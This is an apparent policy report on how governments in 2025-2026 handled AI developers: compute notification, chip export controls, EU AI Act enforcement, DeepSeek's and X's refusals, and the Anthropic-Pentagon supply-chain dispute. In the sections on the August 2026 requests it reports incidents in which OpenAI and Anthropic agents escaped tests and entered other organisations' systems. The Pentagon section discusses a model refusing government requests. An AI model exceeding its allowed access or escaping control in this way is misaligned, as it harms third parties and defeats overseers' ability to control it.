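### No known case of hidden training compute

The lack of a public case is weak evidence about what governments would do if they caught a developer hiding a training run. The Commission has had the power to fine developers for only four months. The American reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, and Commerce treated the answers as confidential. If a European developer missed its deadline, the most visible consequence might be a designation.

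Hidden training compute did not trigger any of the publicly known interventions of 2026. Developers may have complied with notice requirements, since giving notice is easy and a large model usually becomes public anyway. Or some may have hidden training runs without being detected.

In March 2025 the US Commerce Department blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a Chinese research institute that builds large models, restricting exports to it. The academy was among a group of organisations that officials accused of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and chips for customers close to China's military, according to Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*. Officials did not cite failure to declare a training run as a reason for the restrictions.

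American prosecutors have mostly pursued traders for secrecy about chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes allegations that members relabelled chips with an invented brand and helped stage sham inspections. On the day of the Justice Department's announcement, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the smuggled models, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

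### Anthropic's plan to share Mythos more widely

The White House knew about Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, and objected to it in April 2026. Around 50 organisations already had access to the model, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. An administration official confirmed to Lowenkron and Anderson on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan, but their article, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, quotes no official by name.

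Officials opposed wider access to Mythos because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The National Security Agency was already using it. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

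Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was discussing further users with the government. Anthropic had a commercial reason to deny a shortage, but the officials who claimed one were unnamed and published no figures.

The security objection has better support, because a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. The terms of any compromise would help show whether officials were more worried about a shortage of capacity or about misuse. A guaranteed share of capacity for the government would have addressed a shortage, while stricter vetting of new users would have addressed misuse. Neither side appears to have said publicly which of these officials wanted.

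The request was informal, since no law let the White House cap the number of a company's American customers. The dispute shows that being open with the government does not protect a developer from intervention, because advance notice gave officials the chance to object before the new users had access. It may also help explain the NSA's reported push for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

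xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It began with about 100,000 Nvidia chips, the same number as in the example above. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines and ran them without air permits. The county health department's position was that turbines needed no permit if they stayed in one place for less than a year.

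In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the site. Its thermal images suggested that nearly all of them were running, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were in use. On 2 July the health department granted a permit for 15. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the county's interpretation and issued a rule that requires permits for portable turbines of this kind.

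The photographs put pressure on the health department, but they cannot fully explain why it issued the permit, because xAI had applied in January 2025, before the photographs appeared. Neither regulator is known to have made xAI switch off its computers. The department responded to the unpermitted turbines mainly by issuing a permit that limited their emissions.

An air regulator has no reason to ask how many operations a training run uses and no authority to act on the answer, but its decisions could still slow a developer down. Refusing a permit would have reduced the power available to Colossus as surely as a rule about AI could have. Residents who breathe the exhaust also have a much clearer complaint than people worried about a future model.

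### Megaspeed and the suspected diversion of chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials have suspected since 2024 that it diverted some of them to China. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the government's timeline. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls, and the government's joint statement in November 2026 announced no charges.

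On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Officials will apply a presumption of denial to licence applications, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops leading AI models. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Alibaba denying that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and promising to contest the listing.

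The listing may have little effect. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that Commerce left out a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the presumption of refusal should still apply to them. If so, the gap is limited to less powerful chips.

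The government said it listed Megaspeed because it suspected diversion, but that does not explain why the listing took about two years. Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). On 29 October 2026, the *New York Times* reported a close relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Megaspeed was still not on the list, and Commerce listed it ten days later.

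The scandal therefore best explains the timing. Officials sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least the June 2025 visit. Lau and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had investigated for months before the case went to the Justice Department, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

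### Renting restricted chips abroad

American rules stopped Chinese developers from buying the most advanced chips, but developers appeared free to use them without smuggling, by renting access over the internet to data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way.

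On 16 November 2026, Commerce issued a rule to stop the practice. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted places, or to their foreign subsidiaries.
- Chips already installed can also need authorisation if the data centre starts using them for such customers.
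- Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.

TechCrunch calculates that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 750 chips would need about 386 days to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold. The American rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than a typical frontier developer. It also counts the capacity available to a customer, not the operations in a particular run, so officials do not have to find out what the chips were doing.

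The rule's legal basis is less secure, partly for the same reasons that weaken the legal basis of the June order to Anthropic. Commerce had advised that cloud services fall outside export controls, and Congress has not passed the remote access bill that Commerce supported. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law supports the whole rule. Commerce now maintains that its October 2023 controls already prohibited some of these arrangements. That position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, and it exposes companies that relied on the apparent gap to penalties for past business.

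The rule came 18 days after the first report about Huang. Officials had probably started work on it before the scandal, since it is 132 pages long and lawyers had long expected it, but the scandal may have hastened its release. Commerce credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres had been widely known for years, and the main change in November was that failing to act on it became politically riskier.

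### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

Critics object that a count of operations measures the size of a training run, not what the model can do. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that direct tests of ability are the best measure and that a compute threshold can cover too many models. It also quotes the EU AI Office's own description of training compute as an "imperfect proxy".

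A threshold based on training operations can also miss dangerous models. Better algorithms and distillation can produce similar ability with fewer operations. A model can also improve by doing more computing when it answers a question, which the threshold doesn't count. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less accurate over time.

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) accept most of this but defend compute as an "initial filter", because developers can measure it fairly clearly and would find it hard to train a leading model while staying far below the threshold. Capability tests can then separate the dangerous models from the merely large ones. They also recommend updating the threshold regularly and making a named body responsible for the updates.

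Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing such risk. *Article 51* also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, though the figure was still 10^25 in July 2026.

The reply is convincing for notification, where a false alarm means some paperwork for a developer. It is much weaker for deciding whether to restrict a model, because compute doesn't measure safeguards or show who the users are. A compute threshold would have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, although Commerce let them return at different times and on different terms.

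## What happens when a developer refuses an audit or a request for information?

Refusing an official request usually makes matters worse for a developer already under scrutiny, but has rarely caused that scrutiny. The clearest case is from January 2025, when Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot how they used personal data. The companies answered that European law did not apply to them, and the authority blocked the service two days after its request. Companies that stayed out of voluntary schemes have suffered no known penalty.

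The legal position depends on what the developer refuses. If a statute requires an answer, the authority can punish the failure to give one without proving anything else. If an official merely asks, the developer can lawfully refuse, and the official has to find another power to use. The Commerce Department turned to another power in June 2026, after Anthropic did not take two models offline within 90 minutes. A company that declines to join a voluntary scheme breaks no rule, although it may miss out on the easier treatment members receive. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms was different because the government was acting as a customer, not asking for information.

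### DeepSeek's answer to Italy

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its worldwide launch in January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to the two companies that run the chatbot. Garante privacy's *IA* lists the questions: what personal data the companies collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it on servers in China. The companies had 20 days to answer.

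The companies replied almost at once, on 29 January, according to the text of the order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). They claimed that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not cover what they did.

The Garante confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but found that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so the Garante rejected the companies' argument. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect and no end date. Disobeying the order can bring criminal penalties as well as fines.

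The evidence that the reply triggered the order is unusually good. The authority gave the reply as a reason on the day of the order, calling it "entirely unsatisfactory" in its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante privacy, 2025). The order also lists seven GDPR articles that the companies had breached, starting with the duty to cooperate with regulators.

The other six breaches had little to do with the reply. The Garante could find most of them by reading DeepSeek's privacy policy, which was available only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and confirmed that the data went to China. The companies had also not appointed an EU representative. These breaches might have justified an order on their own, since the Garante had restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 even though OpenAI had not refused any request.

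OpenAI then negotiated changes and soon restored the service. DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where the privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended in February 2025. The company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, appointed a local representative, and resumed downloads in late April. Cooperation did not prevent a suspension in either case, but it probably shortened both.

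### Disputes over data from X and xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, bought the social network X in March 2025. That July, Paris prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into whether X had manipulated its recommendation algorithm and extracted data fraudulently. On 21 July, X announced that it had refused to give investigators the algorithm and real-time data about users' posts. The company called the investigation political and claimed a legal right to refuse.

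On 3 February 2026, French investigators searched X's Paris offices. Prosecutors also summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. Investigators often search a company that won't hand over evidence, so X's refusal may well have contributed to the search. But prosecutors had already widened the case to include Holocaust denial and sexual images produced by Grok, and these allegations could have led to a search anyway. No court appears to have ruled on whether X was entitled to refuse.

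The European Commission has pursued X separately under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing access to public data by outside researchers, rather than by the Commission itself. X appealed against the fine. The fine came two years after the Commission opened the case, whereas the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted against DeepSeek within two days, partly because it could use the urgent powers in data protection law.

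In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X, over sexual images generated by Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission also ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The order protects evidence and does not mean that X had withheld any.

xAI has also gone to court to avoid disclosing information. In December 2025 it sued California over a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law exposed trade secrets and compelled speech. A federal judge declined to suspend the law early in 2026. A lawsuit is the safest way to refuse, because a judge decides whether the demand is lawful before the company has to risk a penalty. It is also slow, and a company that loses its request for a suspension must comply while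 the case continues.

### How the EU can escalate

The Commission would normally use its powers under the AI Act in this order.

1. **Request for information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.
2. **Evaluation of the model.** The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult a board of member states' representatives before it tests a model. The office can investigate a systemic risk this way however well the developer has answered.
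3. **Corrective measures.** These can go as far as a recall of the model. A developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
4. **Fines.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

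For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer faces the same maximum for an unsafe model, an unanswered request, a refusal to give access or a failure to take corrective measures, so it cannot count on a smaller fine by hiding a breach. A refusal is also much easier to prove than a failure to manage risk.

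Refusing a request for information can also lead to an evaluation, because insufficient information is one of the two grounds on which the Commission can order one. An evaluation is far more intrusive than a request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what evaluators may require, including the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators can have the same access as the developer's own employees, and can make the developer turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. The developer may object that an outside expert is not independent, for example because the expert has recently worked for a competitor.

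The Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal to answer questions would probably not meet this test unless the Commission already had evidence of danger from another source. Without interim measures, the process is slow, because the developer must have at least 21 days just to respond to the preliminary findings.

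### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August.

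In some of the requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission chose these companies because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

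The copyright requests are a rare case in which developers' silence led to a formal step, though a mild one. The companies that had failed to publish a summary had also apparently breached a legal duty. But Virkkunen also said that some developers got no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission.

Lawyers could argue about how binding the August requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and can be punished only for giving a false answer. Mondaq describes a similar rule for AI systems, the products built on models. For the models themselves, however, Article 91 obliges the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The companies therefore had a legal duty to answer, but in practice, according to Euractiv,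 the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that ignored the first.

No company is publicly known to have refused. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. The Commission had not named the companies or announced any finding against them.

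The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, after the summer's incidents in which their AI agents entered other organisations' systems. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

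Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, and she did not accuse either of withholding anything. But she said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A company that is trying to cooperate can therefore still give a regulator an incomplete answer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes other ways the AI Office has set up to learn of problems, including a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on a developer's model.

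The next step may be formal proceedings. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies. If the plan goes ahead, the first two developers to face proceedings under these rules will have answered the Commission's requests, so the incidents would explain the escalation much better than any lack of cooperation.

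Both companies may still have grounds to resist. The AI Act exempts some research and testing, and lawyers whom Constantin mentions argue that it therefore does not cover the incidents, which happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources respond that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. A company that relied on the exemption would be claiming, as DeepSeek did, that the law did not apply to it. Its case would be much stronger than DeepSeek's, because the limits of the research exemption are untested, while DeepSeek denied operating in Italy when Italians were using its website.

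### Declining to join a voluntary scheme

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out ways to comply with the AI Act in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed. Meta announced that month that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

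Neither company is known to have suffered a penalty for its choice. The Act still applies to both, so each must show by other means that it meets the obligations covered by the parts of the code it did not sign. The Commission warned at the time that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It has not published a list of who received the August requests, so the public cannot tell whether they did. One definite advantage of signing is that Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

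The code may also be less optional than it looks. Virkkunen told the reporters in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Act requires developers to evaluate these models and try to make them misbehave, but it leaves room for them to do this internally. The code makes outside testing the norm. If the AI Office now treats outside testing as a legal requirement, declining the code would help a company avoid very little.

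Before August 2026, the Commission could get access to a model only if the developer agreed. In May, OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos Preview without reaching an agreement. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a spokesperson publicly contrasted the two companies and said an offer like OpenAI's would be "an ideal outcome" of the talks with Anthropic too, but would not say whether the Commission had asked for access. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that the meetings had not yet dealt with access. It is therefore doubtful that Anthropic refused anything, and the only visible consequence for it was the spokesperson's unflattering comparison.

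In September 2026 the White House asked laboratories to let American agencies test new models before the UK's AI Security Institute did. Neither government can require such tests, so a laboratory could lawfully decline or keep its existing arrangements with the institute. No laboratory appears to have publicly refused. But after the June order against Anthropic, a request from Washington carries a threat that a British request does not, so the lack of public refusals doesn't show that the laboratories agreed willingly.

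### Few audits exist to refuse

Hardly any laws yet require frontier developers to be audited. The AI Office can evaluate models under Article 92, but it has not announced any use of this power. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have annual independent audits, but only from 2028. California's auditor registry can help a developer or an official find a qualified auditor, but it does not by itself oblige any developer to hire one. The audits promised in the White House accord are voluntary.

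OpenAI may face a compulsory audit sooner through a different law. According to iTnews, the Commission said in the spring that ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The largest services under that act must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors the data they need. The audit would cover matters such as illegal content and risks to users, but it would not ordinarily examine an unreleased model's hacking ability or whether agents in a test could escape.

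So far, a company accused of "refusing an audit" has usually turned down a request or a voluntary commitment. Nobody can yet know how an authority would respond to a developer that denied access to a lawful auditor. The DeepSeek order is a poor guide because the Garante was enforcing a mature law with well-tested emergency powers.

### Does refusal start an intervention or make it more severe?

Official action has usually begun before a developer refuses, because an authority must first make a demand. DeepSeek dismissed questions the Garante had already sent, and X withheld its algorithm after French prosecutors had opened their case. In both cases, something other than the refusal had drawn the authority's attention. Companies can decline a voluntary scheme before any official action against them, and those refusals have had the smallest visible consequences.

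The evidence that refusal makes an intervention more severe is fairly good for DeepSeek and weaker elsewhere. The Garante moved from questions to a block in two days and cited DeepSeek's reply as a reason. In the French case, new allegations arrived between the refusal and the search. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order came after Anthropic did not withdraw its models, but officials may already have decided to act. The EU's copyright requests are the best evidence that silence can also prompt an intervention, although they reached only the second step of the severity scale in practice, or the fourth if one counts the legal duty to answer.

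How severe the consequences are depends heavily on the powers the authority already had. The Garante and the Commerce Department each had a power that took immediate effect against a service people were using, and both used it within days. The French prosecutors could search an office but left X running. Under the AI Act, a developer that refused to answer would probably face a second letter, then an evaluation or a fine, with time to change its mind at each stage.

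## Does a state's dependence on a model protect its maker or invite control?

A government that relies on a company's AI model has a reason not to harm the company, but also a reason to control it, so that nobody else decides how officials may use the model. Dependence did little to protect the developer in the clearest case so far, the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last limits on military use and, when the company refused, tried to cut it off from all defence business. Officials became more accommodating in April, once Anthropic had a new model that they wanted and could not yet get elsewhere.

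### How far the military relied on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to a dedicated version, Claude Gov, through other contractors' platforms. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

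Claude was therefore well established, but these facts don't show how hard it was to replace. The phase-out period is a better clue. When President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expelled Anthropic in February 2026, both allowed up to six months to phase it out. The military also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department probably would not have kept using a supplier it called a danger if it could easily have switched.

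This reliance gave Anthropic limited leverage. Undisputed evidence in the case showed that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The company could still refuse to supply the next model.

### What Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

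Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. The military's version of the usage policy already permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

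Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, has since described the refusal more broadly. He told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court found that only two uses were still in dispute, so he may have been thinking of restrictions that Anthropic had offered to drop.

The Pentagon had worked within these two limits for about two years, and objected to them when it planned to use Claude more widely. This fits the prediction that dependence invites control. But Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, so the demand may have come more from a new general policy than from reliance on Claude.

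### Two opposite threats

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of the model. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

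The two threats imply that Anthropic is both too dangerous to use and too important to lose, which can hardly both be true, but they are consistent as bargaining tactics because each makes refusal worse for the company. Hegseth also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, which suggests he thought he could do without Claude.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

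### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, because cases under one of the statutes go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
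| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does an open restriction count? | No, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | Yes, if the supplier trains the restriction into the model, whatever its motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

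The difference in wording explains much of the split over what counts as a supply-chain risk, but not why the courts disagreed about what triggered the designations.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. The private talks had stayed polite, and nobody had mentioned such a risk until the dispute reached the press. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the D.C. Circuit's majority said the Pentagon excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

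Lin also relied on the timing of the penalties, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing is weak evidence, because Hegseth had set the deadline three days earlier and would presumably have acted on it even if Amodei had refused in private. The memorandum is much stronger evidence because it gives the publicity as a reason. Most plausibly, the refusal started the dispute and the publicity made the penalties harsher. The ban on all business with military contractors is hard to explain as a security measure, and the government later conceded that no statute authorized it.

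The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first told the court in San Francisco that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

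Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) did not depend on that claim. He reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training Claude to follow them, so a defence system that relied on the model might fail when commanders needed it. The majority pointed to cases in which Claude had already refused government requests. The example in Lin's order is less alarming, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic fixed the problem.

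Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's words supported a different one.

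Both rulings remain in force. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts, but an injunction blocks the wider penalties, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court does not appear to have ruled by the start of December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major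 cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

### Officials still wanted Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, while the designation that the D.C. Circuit later upheld was in effect. The next day, the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

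Other parts of the government were already moving toward working with Anthropic. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed what Anthropic called "opportunities for collaboration". Lin's order cites news reports from around that time that the Office of Management and Budget was drafting protocols to let agencies use the model, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

This was less of an evasion for civilian agencies than it looks, because Lin had issued a temporary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's government-wide ban. NASA was therefore free to use Anthropic's products. The NSA's use is harder to explain because the agency belongs to the Pentagon, which had told its components in March to remove those products within 180 days. They could keep using Claude during that period, but starting to use a new Anthropic model is hard to reconcile with an order to remove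 the old ones.

Michael treated the model and the company separately. In May he told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that officials were handling it across the government because the model was so good at finding and patching security flaws. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

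### Who had more bargaining power?

The Pentagon's greatest leverage over Anthropic was its influence over other companies. Its own agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. But Anthropic told the court that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. The March injunction removed most of this pressure, and investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November.

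Anthropic's power depended on whether officials could get an equivalent model from someone else. In February they believed they could, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In April no other company had publicly shown a model as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, so officials who wanted one had to deal with Anthropic. Dependence therefore seems to protect a developer mainly while it has no close rival, and in this industry that period may last only weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the first Mythos results on one of the British government's main tests.

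Several other things had changed by April, however. The court had blocked most of the penalties 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos. White House and Treasury officials, who had not fought with the company, were leading the talks. Defensive security work did not involve surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, so neither side had to give way on the original dispute. Anthropic also made agreement easier by committing substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

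The protection was also limited. Official interest in Mythos Preview did not stop the Commerce Department from forcing its successor, Mythos 5, offline in June. Needing the model also led officials to seek a say in who else could have it. In April, the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview partly to protect the government's own use of it.

### Could the Defense Production Act remove a model's safeguards?

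Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The act's power to prioritize government orders works in three steps.

1. The government places a "rated order", which the company must accept or reject in writing within a few weeks at most.
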